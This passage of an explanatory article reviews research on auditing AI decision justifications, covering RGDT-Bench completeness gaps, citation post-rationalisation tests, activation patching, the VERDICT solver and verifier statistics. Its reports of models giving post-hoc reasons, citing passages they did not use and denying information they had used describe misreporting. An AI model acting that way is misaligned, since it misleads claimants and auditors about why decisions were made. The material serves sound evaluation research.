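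An exact quote shows that certain words appear in a document, and it saves the reader from searching a long guideline for them. It doesn't show that the words support the claim, that the guideline is current, or that the next sentence contains no exception. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also point out that even a fully supported claim may be clinically wrong or unsafe, for instance if the source is out of date, and that a poorly quoted claim may be right. Their test was also favourable, because GPT-4o-mini wrote every question from a passage that contained the answer, and real questions often have no such passage.

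### Where the list of required grounds comes from

To measure completeness, someone first has to write a reference that lists the rules, conditions and facts a full justification of the particular decision would contain.

For *Evaluating Transparent Reasoning in Large Language Models for Accountable Critical Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues had nine physicians annotate 511 hospital notes, and three senior colleagues checked their work. For each step towards the diagnosis, the physicians marked the observations in the note that supported it and explained why. Law students did the same for 86 Chinese criminal rulings. The physicians followed graphs of the diagnostic steps in clinical guidelines. If a note lacked an observation that the graph called for, such as the result of a test nobody had ordered, they added a plausible one. This made every reference annotation complete, but it also removed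 a common difficulty of real cases, having to decide when some of the evidence is missing.

Zhao and colleagues built RGDT-Bench from four existing datasets, which gives it four kinds of task:

- Policy: answer a question about how a policy applies to someone's circumstances.
- Contract: judge between two and six conditions from a contract and combine them into a decision.
- Regulation: do the same with between one and seven conditions from an administrative rule.
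- Transaction: decide whether a proposed basketball transaction complies with a rule manual.

The benchmark has 452 cases. Each has a version that supplies the relevant rules and facts. The contract and transaction cases have two more versions, one with added passages that look relevant but don't affect the decision, and one with a longer stretch of the original document. This makes 904 prompts. Six open-weight models answered each prompt 16 times, giving 86,784 responses.

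### Five checks on each response

To label the responses, Zhao and colleagues first had GPT-5.6 Sol read each model's reasoning and list the rules, judgments and evidence that it stated, without correcting errors or filling gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol did not see the reference. A fixed program then compared its list with the reference in five checks:

- Rule use: each condition judgment rests on the rule passages that govern it.
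- Condition: the reasoning states every required condition and judges it as the reference does, including any that the facts leave unresolved.
- Evidence: the facts of the case support each judgment.
- Aggregation: the reasoning combines all the required conditions in the way the rules prescribe, and the result matches the decision given.
- Outcome: the decision is right.

Let R₁ to R₅ each be 1 if the response passes that check and 0 if it fails. The completeness label is their product:

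W = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

A single failure makes W equal to 0. Where a case has several acceptable references, a response counts as complete if W is 1 for any one of them. The main result is what the benchmark calls the correct-answer warrant gap:

gap = (correct answers with W = 0) / (correct answers that the program could check)

Trace A would widen this gap. It passes the outcome check because refusal is the right decision, but it fails the condition check because it omits both the waiver and the policy's coverage.

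### How often correct answers lacked full grounds

In the table below, the first two columns are percentages of all responses, and the last two are percentages of correct answers. Each figure gives equal weight to the eight combinations of task and prompt version.

| Model | Correct decision | Complete grounds | Gap | Gap without the aggregation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all six | 69.4 | 45.2 | 40.2 | 35.7 |
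| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9 | 10.7 | 76.7 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1 | 26.1 | 48.8 | 46.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4 | 47.9 | 36.7 | 32.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.7 | 56.3 | 28.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8 | 63.5 | 25.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7 | 66.6 | 24.8 | 17.5 |

On average, 40.2% of correct answers had incomplete grounds. The two DeepSeek models, the oldest and least accurate of the six, raise that average considerably. The other four average about 29%. Better models had smaller gaps, but the improvement may be slowing. Qwen3.5-27B was almost four points more accurate than Qwen3.5-9B, yet its gap was only 0.6 points smaller.

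Among correct answers with incomplete grounds, 44.5% failed the check on rule use, 41.6% failed aggregation, 33.9% failed evidence and 32.3% failed conditions. About a third of these answers failed at least two checks, so the figures add up to more than 100%. Longer documents lowered the share of complete justifications by an average of 6.7 points compared with the short version of the same case, while adding misleading passages had almost no effect. This is discouraging for systems that retrieve whole sections of a policy to avoid missing an exception. However, the longer prompts also changed where the relevant passages appeared, so length alone may not explain the drop.

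### How much of the gap is real?

Some of these justifications were good enough for the decision. In one contract case, gpt-oss-120b had to judge three conditions, on returning, copying and retaining material, and any contradicted condition made the answer negative. The model judged all three correctly and based its answer on the one that was contradicted. The program marked the grounds incomplete because the last step left out the other two conditions, but the reasoning contained nothing false and showed why the answer was negative.

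Dropping the aggregation check removes cases like this one, but the mean gap falls only from 40.2% to 35.7%. Many of the remaining failures are more serious than omissions. In the test set, 1,237 correct answers contained at least one judgment of a condition that differed from the reference, while only 391 left out a required condition.

The program's labels contain errors. Human reviewers examined 360 responses and agreed with the label on 84.2% of them. They agreed with 92.7% of the "complete" labels, but the program gave that label to only 78.5% of the justifications they considered complete. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than reported. If the same error rates held for all correct answers, the complete share would rise from 59.8% to about 71% (59.8 × 0.927 / 0.785), and the mean gap would fall from 40% to about 29%. For the four stronger models, the gap would fall from 29%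 to about 16%. These corrections are rough because the 360 responses came from preselected groups, not a simple random sample.

The prompts may also have enlarged the gap. Zhao and colleagues did not always ask the models for every ground, and the program assessed the models' working notes, not a justification written for a claimant or a doctor. In the clinical study, asking for support for every point raised the share of fully supported claims, so asking for every required condition might help here too, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this. None of the six models that answered the prompts was a closed frontier model, so the size of the gap in the strongest current systems is unknown.

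Even by the lower estimates, a sizeable share of correct decisions have a missing or faulty ground. An organisation that measured only accuracy would not find these cases.

### Can another model spot the missing grounds?

A verifier could in theory catch these responses before release. Zhao and colleagues tested fourteen language models as judges and three models that other researchers had trained to score answers. All seventeen received the prompt, the reasoning and the decision, but not the reference.

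They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To see what it means, pick one complete and one incomplete justification at random. AUROC is the probability that the evaluator gives the complete one the higher score, counting ties as half:

AUROC = Pr(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ Pr(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the score of the complete justification and s⁻ is the score of the incomplete one. Random scoring gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

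GPT-5.6 Sol was the best evaluator on a mixture of right and wrong decisions, scoring 70.19%. An evaluator can do well on such a mixture by recognising wrong decisions, because the justification for a wrong decision never counts as complete. When Zhao and colleagues kept only correct decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 53.44%, and the best score was 57.69%, from Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model. Llama-3.1-70B passed 98% of the complete justifications but flagged only 11% of the incomplete ones.

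The fourteen evaluators may be better than this result suggests. Their instructions were to allow harmless omissions, but the labels counted every omission. An evaluator that accepted the contract answer above would have followed its instructions and still lost marks. Errors in the labels would also have lowered the scores. The evaluators predicted these labels poorly, but the test can't show whether they failed to notice missing grounds or differed from the labels on which grounds are necessary.

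A reward model (a model that outputs a score instead of text) trained on the labels reached 69.24% on correct decisions, compared with 58.87% for a matched model that had the same inputs but was trained only to recognise correct decisions. Some of this improvement may come from learning the program's particular standard, including its mistakes. Used as a filter at its chosen threshold, the better model would still catch only 33.6% of the incomplete justifications attached to correct decisions, and it would wrongly flag 15.8% of the complete ones.

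### Which facts decide the case?

RGDT-Bench treats all required grounds alike, though some matter more to a particular decision than others. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, Zhang and colleagues try to identify the ones that matter. They call a piece of evidence decision-critical if changing it alone could change the decision the rules require.

The calculation uses the aggregation function A, which turns condition states into a decision. It sets one condition to each of its three possible states in turn, leaves the others as they are, and works out the decision each time:

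T(c) = A(all other conditions unchanged, this condition set to c)

If T gives the same decision for all three states, no change to the evidence for that condition can matter. The cellar case, where payment requires coverage and a claim that was either on time or excused, gives these results:

| Evidence | Condition | If satisfied | If not satisfied | If unknown | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
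| Surveyor's report, groundwater damage | Covered | Pay | Refuse | Insufficient evidence | Yes |
| Insurer's letter, groundwater damage | Excused | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | No |
| Insurer's letter, burst pipe | Excused | Pay | Refuse | Insufficient evidence | Yes |

Trace A omits both the surveyor's report and the waiver. For this refusal, omitting the report is worse, because the report contains the only finding that makes the refusal right.

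The table assumes that each document can put its condition into any of the three states, which may not be true of real evidence. If a plumber had also stated that the pipes were intact, removing the surveyor's report might leave "covered" unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore edit the text itself. They delete a piece of evidence, or have GPT-5.4 reverse, weaken or strengthen it, or replace it with another fact, relevant or irrelevant. A model then judges the condition again from all the evidence in the edited case, with humans reviewing disagreements, and A gives the new decision. In their test set, 53% of the edits that changed a condition left the decision the same.

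A, not a language model, calculates the decision for the edited case, so the method shows which facts are decisive under the rules but not which facts a language model used.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on thousands of these edits. In the test, it saw only the original case, with one piece of evidence marked, and had to answer whether changing that evidence could change the decision. It was right on 68.28% of 207 items. The same model without this training scored 60.07%, and the best of the other trained models scored 63.77%. Since 122 of the items were not critical, a program that always answered "not critical" would have scored 58.9%. The trained model did better than that, but it still mislabeled nearly one item in three. The cases were also simple, with rules that required either all of their conditions or any one of them. The test did not cover rules that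 mix the two, such as the cellar rule.

A reviewer could use a more accurate version to decide which judgments to check first. The record would still need to include the other grounds, in case an appeal changes the facts.

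## Did the cited rules and evidence produce the decision?

An evidence chain can be complete and fully supported even if it did not produce the decision. Suppose the insurer's system learned to refuse late claims because most late claims in its training data failed, and it then writes Trace B as its reasons for a refusal. This is post-rationalisation, and Trace B would read the same if the groundwater had led to the refusal.

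To find out whether the cited rules and evidence produced the decision, a tester has to intervene and run the system again, because asking the model may only produce another explanation made to fit its answer. There are four main ways to intervene.

| Intervention | In the cellar case | Result that counts against faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or alter the cited passage | Delete the groundwater exclusion from Clause 1 | The system still refuses for lack of coverage |
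| Plant words that fit the answer | Add "rising groundwater" to a clause about garden sheds | The citation moves to the garden sheds |
| Change the pivotal fact | Replace the surveyor's report with one that finds a burst pipe | The system still refuses |
| Edit the reasoning midway | Insert "the pipe burst, so the policy covers this" into the model's working | The system refuses without explaining why it dropped that conclusion |

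A single failed test is weak evidence, because the other documents in the file could be enough for a refusal even if the surveyor's report produced the original one. Failure rates over many cases, compared with a control run, are more informative. The LPG experiment used the first method in the table, deleting rules from moderation policies.

### Do citations follow the source or the wording?

Wallat and colleagues first described this problem for citations in 2024 and tested for it by adding irrelevant text to documents. They reasoned that if the answer stays the same, text added to one document shouldn't make the model cite it for a claim that came from another. They used Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents with citations. The questions came from a set of real queries that Wikipedia can answer. For each question, the model received five passages and wrote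 a cited answer. The experimenters then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and asked again. A phrase like that states no fact, so it gives the model no reason to cite the document.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had rated it relevant but had not cited it.

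The abstract reports this as "up to 57% of the citations". That is one model's rate in the condition that gave the highest result, after the experimenters had altered a document to attract a citation. It isn't the share of ordinary citations that Command R+ attached after the fact. Wallat and colleagues didn't run the test without the planted words, so the figures don't show how many of these citations the planting caused.

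Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control. They define the attributable rate as

attributable rate = Pr(cites the passage | words planted) − Pr(cites the passage | no words planted)

The researchers planted four consecutive words from a cited sentence in a passage, and counted a hit only if the model then cited that passage for the same sentence. When they used a relevant passage that the model had not cited, the control rate was zero by design, because without the planted words the input was unchanged and the model, which always chose its most probable next token, repeated its original answer.

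The control matters most for passages that the model already cites for another sentence. The tester chose only passages that the model had cited, so if any citation of such a passage counts, the rate without planting is 100%. The rate after planting is 79% to 90%, which on its own would look like frequent post-rationalisation. The 55% that Wallat and colleagues found in their version of this condition is therefore hard to interpret without a control.

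Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to find correct answers improves its citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. All four models received the same five passages for each question. The table gives the percentage of cited sentences for which the citation moved to a relevant but previously uncited passage.

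| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

These rates are far below 57%, but the two studies used different models, prompts, planted phrases and ways of counting, so we can't tell how much of the drop each difference explains. The rates also vary with the documents, so a rate measured on Wikipedia questions is a poor guide to how often citations would move in an insurance file.

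Rewarding the agents for correct answers didn't improve their citations. Only one of the twelve comparisons with the base model was statistically significant, and in that one R-Search did worse, by 3.0 percentage points on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so it may have missed smaller improvements. The agents had also been trained to run their own searches but couldn't do so here, and Search-R1 declined to answer up to 52% of the questions in a set. Still, the result fits the training method, which didn't reward any agent for citing the passage it had used.

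A model that moves its citation to the altered passage may be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words do appear there. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies. It is a poor explanation for the example they print. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The experimenters then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited that summary instead. The added words don't name the role, and the article that does was still available.

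The test also can't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times and put the wrong citation number beside it, or it may have remembered the name from training. A model whose citation doesn't change could also have answered from memory. So these rates measure how easily matching words lead a model to cite a source, not how many answers the model produced without using the sources.

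### How one model decides to cite

Tracing the computation inside a model can reveal more than reading its output. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model. They ran each question twice, once with a document that answered it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They prompted the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

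They then used activation patching, which copies the model's internal values at one point from one run into the other. To measure the effect, they compared the model's preference for opening a citation bracket with its preference for ending the sentence:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the strength of that preference in one run. "Clean" is the run with the relevant document, "corrupted" is the run with the unrelated one, and "patched" is the corrupted run with the copied values. A score of 0 means the copied values had no effect, and 1 means they fully restored the preference for citing.

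Copying the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. The question is the same in both runs, but in the clean run the word has already appeared in the document, and the values at its second appearance seem to mark the match. The values at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, though we would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there.

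Van Dort and Heuss could also change the citations while hardly affecting the answers. When they amplified the components that promote citing by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out. So a developer could make a model cite more often without making it rely more on its sources.

The mechanism may be less crude than it appeared in the experiment. The unrelated documents were about other subjects, so the model could distinguish them from relevant ones just by matching the name. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. The detailed tracing also covered only short questions with a single document. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer itself, so their results don't show whether it uses the same mechanism to answer and to cite. If the finding carries over to longer files, a model could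 cite a clause because it mentions water damage, whether or not it used the clause to decide.

### Deriving the decision from the stated grounds

Another approach is to build the system so that the decision has to come from the recorded conditions. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, in which language models read the text and a solver decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial.

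First, a language model turns the trial's entry criteria into a logical formula made of small conditions, such as a diagnosis, an age limit or a laboratory value. A model then goes through the patient's record and gives each condition one of three labels:

- Observed: the record settles the condition, and the system stores the evidence.
- Imputed: the record is silent, but a written rule for missing data supplies a value.
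- Unresolved: neither the record nor the rule settles it.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks whether the formula and the observed and imputed values can all be true together. If they can, the patient is eligible. A related program, a MaxSMT solver, then finds the pivotal conditions, the smallest set of values that would have to change to reverse the decision. A language model puts the result into words for the clinician.

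For the cellar claim, the formula would be

pay = covered AND (on time OR excused)

The recorded values are covered = false, on time = false and excused = true. These values rule out payment, so the solver returns a refusal. Changing "covered" alone would reverse the refusal, so coverage is the pivotal condition. Without the insurer's letter, "excused" would also be false, and the solver would have to change coverage and one of the other two values. VERDICT derives the decision and the reason from the same formula and values, so it couldn't refuse because of the date and then give coverage as the reason.

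The solver can fill in unresolved conditions in whatever way makes the patient eligible. VERDICT accepted a 65-year-old man for a trial on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, after confirming only that he was old enough and that the exclusions for pregnancy didn't apply. It listed twelve items to check at his first visit, including whether a scan had confirmed the clot. This makes sense for screening, where a doctor sees the patient before the trial begins. But if an insurer copied the design without a rule for missing data, and the surveyor's report went missing, the system would approve the cellar claim and list coverage as an assumption.

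VERDICT's F1 was 0.016 to 0.096 higher than that of the best alternative language-model matcher with each of the six underlying models tested. With GPT-4.1, it scored 0.900 on 552 patient-trial pairs, compared with 0.884 for the best alternative. A panel of GPT-5 judges supplied the reference answers for those pairs. On 363 pairs with official human judgments, VERDICT scored 0.828 with GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.776 for the best alternative. All the patient records were synthetic.

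### Changing the facts that supposedly decided the case

The VERDICT study calls a system self-faithful if changing the pivotal conditions it reports also changes its decision. If d is the original decision and d′ the decision on the changed case, then

flip rate = (cases where d ≠ d′) / (cases tested)

VERDICT's flip rate is 100% by construction when the researchers change the solver's values directly. That guarantee doesn't cover the language models that read the text, so the researchers also tested the whole system on rewritten patient records.

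The researchers took cases that a system had rejected and extracted its stated reasons. One language model rewrote the record to remove those reasons, and another discarded rewrites that were incoherent, failed to remove the reasons or introduced a new reason for rejection. The original system then judged the new record. If it still rejected the patient, its stated reasons were not enough to explain the rejection. A clinician later checked a sample of the rewrites, and the researchers used the clinician's verdicts to correct the flip rates.

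| System | Raw flip rate (%) | Rewrites the clinician accepted | Corrected flip rate (%, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 84.3 | 7 of 15 | 80.9 (56.0–95.0) |
| Chain of thought, GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 15 of 18 | 72.7 (65.0–82.3) |
| Chain of thought, GPT-5 | 59.5 | 13 of 17 | 67.3 (56.3–83.7) |
| TrialGPT | 61.1 | 14 of 16 | 55.3 (41.4–61.4) |
| LLMMatch, asked what would have to change | 57.7 | 14 of 16 | 55.8 (44.1–66.9) |
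| LLMMatch | 48.9 | 14 of 18 | 51.4 (39.8–67.9) |
| ZSPM | 26.6 | 16 of 18 | 24.1 (17.4–29.7) |

The chain-of-thought matchers write out their reasoning before deciding. LLMMatch judges each criterion and then combines the results. TrialGPT and ZSPM are matchers from earlier research.

The correction estimates the flip rate among valid rewrites only:

corrected rate = (p₁ × N₁) / (p₁ × N₁ + p₂ × N₂)

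N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of cases that did and didn't flip, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of rewrites the clinician accepted in each group. For VERDICT, the clinician accepted 4 of 8 rewrites that flipped and 3 of 7 that didn't, so the formula gives (0.50 × 218) / (0.50 × 218 + 0.43 × 60), or 81%. The counts of 218 and 60 come from a set of cases that was filtered differently from the set used for the raw rate.

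The correction shrinks the gap between VERDICT and the best chain-of-thought matcher from almost 20 points to about 8. The intervals for both chain-of-thought matchers fall inside VERDICT's, so the audit can't establish that VERDICT does better than either on real text. This is partly because more than half of VERDICT's audited rewrites were faulty, compared with about a sixth for the other systems. A larger audit might confirm or eliminate VERDICT's lead.

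Two findings still hold. ZSPM's interval lies entirely below all the others, so its stated reasons explain its rejections unusually badly. And no language-model matcher's interval extends above 84%, so each of them probably still rejects at least 16% of patients after a valid rewrite has removed its stated objections. Asking LLMMatch to list everything that would have to change didn't solve this. Its corrected rate rose by only about four points, well within the uncertainty.

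A decision can fail to flip even when the stated reason was true. A patient may be both too old and too ill for a trial. If the matcher's explanation cites only age, changing the age leaves the illness, and the matcher rightly rejects the patient again. Age may well have contributed to the first rejection, but the explanation was incomplete. The flip rate therefore reflects both faithfulness and completeness. A system could also raise its rate by listing every objection it can generate, because removing them all would probably remove the real one too. The researchers tested only changes from ineligible to eligible, so the results don't show whether removing the stated grounds for an approval would reverse it.

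The solver guarantees that "not covered" led to the refusal, but even a perfect flip rate inside the solver can't show why the language model recorded "not covered". The model may have guessed from the late date and attached the surveyor's report as evidence, and the record would look the same as if it had relied on the report. VERDICT makes this problem smaller because an auditor can test one condition at a time.

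### Editing the reasoning itself

Systems without a solver often rely on the model's written reasoning to connect the evidence to the decision. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested whether that reasoning controls the answer by inserting a plausible but flawed argument at the start of the reasoning and letting the model continue. The test covered twelve open models on up to 7,186 problems and counted only cases where the flawed argument conflicted with the model's original conclusion.

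An output counted as faithful if the insertion changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer, and if the reasoning and the answer agreed both before and after the insertion. Disagreement between them was allowed only if the model openly explained a change of position. By this measure, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful.

The most common failure was a break in the argument after the insertion. For example, a model might follow the flawed argument to its end and then give its original answer without explanation. The model may have recovered from the error and answered correctly, but anyone who later read the record would find reasons that support a different decision.

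Faithfulness varied more by model and task than by model size. Qwen3-32B was faithful in 73.3% of cases, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b was faithful in 27.5%. On average, the models were faithful on 70.2% of multiple-choice legal questions and 28.1% of mathematics problems. Han and colleagues suggest that an error in mathematics forces a model to change its reasoning, while a legal question leaves room to argue for the inserted position. If so, the higher legal score partly reflects how easily the models adopted a bad argument.

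Training may also matter. In two model families, the versions trained on worked examples scored about 60%. Further reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct answers in a set format, lowered the scores to 46.3% and 50.9%. The citation test used a different measure, and rewarding correct answers had little effect on it. The reward did not make the stated grounds more faithful in either case.

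The 49.7% does not estimate how often ordinary reasoning misleads, because someone else wrote the inserted argument and a model may treat it differently from its own. The scoring is also harsh on models that openly identify the flaw and return to their original conclusion. They fail the second requirement because neither their conclusion nor their answer has changed, but an auditor would probably regard this as good behaviour. These cases were less common than broken arguments.

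Han and colleagues couldn't run the same test reliably on closed models, whose providers restrict changes to the reasoning. When they supplied the flawed argument in a separate message, the models often treated it as something the user had said. An organisation that rents such a model can still change the documents and the facts of the case, so it can run the other three tests in the table at the start of this section.

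### Does the cause matter if anyone can check the grounds?

Judges and officials also reach decisions by intuition and write their reasons afterwards. On one view, what matters to the losing party is whether those reasons hold up. Bowers and Ludäscher make this argument for AI systems in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*. They cite research in which models gave unfaithful explanations and even denied using information they had demonstrably used. They conclude that users should ask for evidence they can verify without trusting the model, instead of relying on accounts of how it reasoned.

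Their clearest example is a proof that N = 474,397,531 is a prime number. The model supplied the factors of N − 1, which are 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, and a "witness" number a. Anyone can then check two things:

- a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by N.
- a^((N−1)/p) does not leave remainder 1, for each of the primes p = 2, 3, 5 and 251.

Together these facts prove that N is prime. The certificate is easy to check, even though it may be hard to find. The proof is equally good whether the model found the number a by calculation, by luck or in its training data.

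Some rule-based decisions come close to this. If the policy is in force, the surveyor is right and Clause 1 excludes groundwater, the insurer doesn't owe the money, whatever first led the system to refuse. A causal test would add nothing to the justification for that refusal, and a claimant who accepts those grounds can't win an appeal by proving that the system refused because of the date.

But this argument depends on the grounds being complete. A prime certificate contains everything the checker needs, whereas an evidence chain doesn't show which exceptions it left out. To check for any, the checker has to search the policy again, which may take as long as deciding the case from scratch. The previous section's findings on missing grounds suggest that this search is often necessary.

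Bowers and Ludäscher's legal example shows how a check can fall short. They asked a model whether a disability-rights campaigner could sue a hotel over its booking website when she never intended to stay there. From four court briefs, the model built a map of 40 arguments, with 52 attacks and 40 supporting links between them, and wrote a program to verify it. The program confirms that every link connects two arguments in the map, but it doesn't test whether the arguments are sound, as the model pointed out. The program also prints that the arguments are consistent with the order in which the parties filed their briefs. The published code never compares the dates, so a reader who ran the program without reading the code would wrongly believe that the order had been checked.

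Checkable grounds offer less protection where the rules leave room for discretion. Suppose a clause lets the insurer excuse a late claim if the delay was "reasonable". Two claimants each spent six weeks in hospital. The system excuses one because of the hospital stay and refuses the other because she could have telephoned. A reviewer might accept either reason. If the claimants' postcodes made the difference, that would not appear in either record, and both would still pass an independent check. Even a rule with a fixed structure can require this kind of judgment, for example about whether an omission was "grossly negligent".

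Knowing what caused a decision also helps in predicting later ones. An auditor might read a hundred refusals from the system that refuses late claims by habit and explains the refusals afterwards. All are for late claims with groundwater damage and a letter excusing the delay. Every trace correctly cites Clause 1, so the auditor concludes that the system accepts the letters. The next late claim has the same letter but damage from a burst pipe, and the system refuses it. The auditor could not have predicted this from the traces, but could have found the habit by replacing the surveyor's report in one earlier case with a report describing a burst pipe and running the case again.

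Detecting bias requires a similar test, because the traces may not mention the fact that influenced the decisions. An auditor can, for example, change only the postcode and see whether the decision changes, or compare decisions across many similar claimants. Even if every refusal has a valid reason, the system can still discriminate by searching harder for reasons to refuse some people than others.

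## Can a verification pass tell wrong answers from right ones?

An auditor can swap one document in a file and run the case again, but most systems rely on a quicker check that passes or flags each draft once before release. Recall is the share of wrong drafts that the check flags, and specificity is the share of right drafts that it passes. Rewriting a flagged draft is a separate step that can introduce new errors, so it helps to measure recall and specificity first.

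### A thousand drafts

Suppose an insurer's system drafts 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and its verifier has a recall of 70% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Right drafts | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Before the check, 10% of the drafts were wrong. Among the 840 that pass, 30 are wrong, or 3.6%. If e is the share of drafts that are wrong, r is recall and s is specificity, then

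error rate among passed drafts = e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)s]

However, 90 of the 160 flags are false alarms, and that proportion rises as the drafts get better. If only 20 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong, the same verifier would flag 14 of them along with 98 correct drafts, so seven in eight flags would be false. A verifier that looks useful on a test set full of mistakes may therefore waste a lot of time in an office where mistakes are rare.

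Now suppose the verifier flags 30% of the wrong drafts and 30% of the right ones. It passes 70 wrong drafts and 630 right ones, so the error rate among passed drafts is 10%, the same as before the check. The insurer can truthfully tell claimants that a second check approved every decision, but that approval doesn't make a decision any more likely to be right. This happens whenever recall and specificity add up to 100%. High recall alone doesn't show that a verifier can tell wrong drafts from right ones, since a verifier that flagged every draft would have a recall of 100%.

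Both figures also depend on what counts as a wrong answer. A verifier could catch nearly every citation to the wrong document and still approve Trace A, the refusal that ignores the insurer's waiver. The evaluators that Zhao and colleagues tested on RGDT-Bench had a similar weakness. They scored close to chance when the decision was right and only the grounds were incomplete.

### What a second look adds

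A verifier can do better than chance only if it uses information that the first pass lacked or ignored. The common kinds of verifier differ greatly in how much of this information they use.

| Verifier | What it adds | Error it could catch in the cellar case | Error it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | Another attempt at the same judgment | A slip in counting the days | A misreading of Clause 3 that the model makes every time |
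| The same model in a fresh context | Distance from its earlier reasoning | A conclusion that followed from an early wrong turn | The same habitual misreading |
| Another model | Different training | A misreading peculiar to the first model | A misreading common to both |
| A model given the source evidence | Text to compare with each claim | A finding about groundwater that cites the insurer's letter | A waiver in a clause that the search never returned |
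| An exact string or citation check | Certainty about the wording | An invented quotation | A real quotation that doesn't support the claim |

Repeating a check helps most when the checks miss different wrong drafts. If two verifiers each miss 30% of wrong drafts and their misses are independent, only 9% will get past both. If they miss the same drafts, the second verifier adds nothing. In practice misses tend to overlap, because some cases are harder than others. A model that misreads a clause once may well misread it again, and two models trained on much the same text may misread it the same way.

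### Asking the same model nine times

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open-weight models answer mathematics, science and common-sense questions with known answers, then judge whether their own answers were right. They compared a single check with nine checks under three voting rules. The first two columns of figures in the table below are their results, averaged over models and question sets, and the last three apply those results to the 1,000 drafts above.

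| When to flag a draft | Recall (%) | Specificity (%) | Wrong drafts passed | Right drafts flagged | Error rate among passed drafts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check finds an error | 68.3 | 66.9 | 32 | 298 | 5.0 |
| Most of nine checks do | 70.2 | 69.9 | 30 | 271 | 4.5 |
| Any of nine checks does | 94.6 | 30.9 | 5 | 622 | 1.9 |
| All nine checks do | 34.7 | 94.6 | 65 | 49 | 7.1 |

Self-checking did better than an empty check here, but a single check would flag about a third of the correct drafts. The voting rules mostly reduce either false flags or missed errors by increasing the other. An insurer that released only drafts with nine approvals would cut its error rate to 1.9% but would hold back 622 correct decisions.

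The majority vote shows how much the nine checks have in common. If each check were independent and caught a wrong answer with probability r, the majority's recall would be

recall of the majority = the sum, for k = 5 to 9, of C(9, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k checks out of nine. With r = 0.683 this gives 88%, and the same sum for specificity gives 86%. The measured figures were 70.2% and 69.9%, barely better than one check. For 5.4% of wrong answers, not one of the nine checks found an error. Independent checks would all miss the same wrong answer about once in 31,000 cases.

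Some of that gap comes from averaging across models. If one model rarely flags anything and another flags a lot, their pooled results will show more unanimous votes than the average rate predicts, even if each model's checks are independent. Whatever the explanation, nine times as much checking raised recall by two points and specificity by three.

These rates are also averages over the rounds of a loop in which the model revised flagged answers and checked them again. In later rounds, recall rose and specificity fell sharply, so an objection became weaker evidence that a draft was wrong.

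### Finding the faulty step

A verifier that can point to the faulty step is more useful than one that only reports that something is wrong. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 worked solutions that Google's PaLM 2 model had written for simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. Annotators with no special training labelled four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then asked five leading models of the time to identify the step with the first mistake or report that there was none.

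GPT-4, the best of the models tested, judged 52.87% of solutions correctly. Giving a model the location of the mistake improved its final answers on all five tasks. In 2023, therefore, finding errors was harder than correcting them, even in problems that an untrained person could check.

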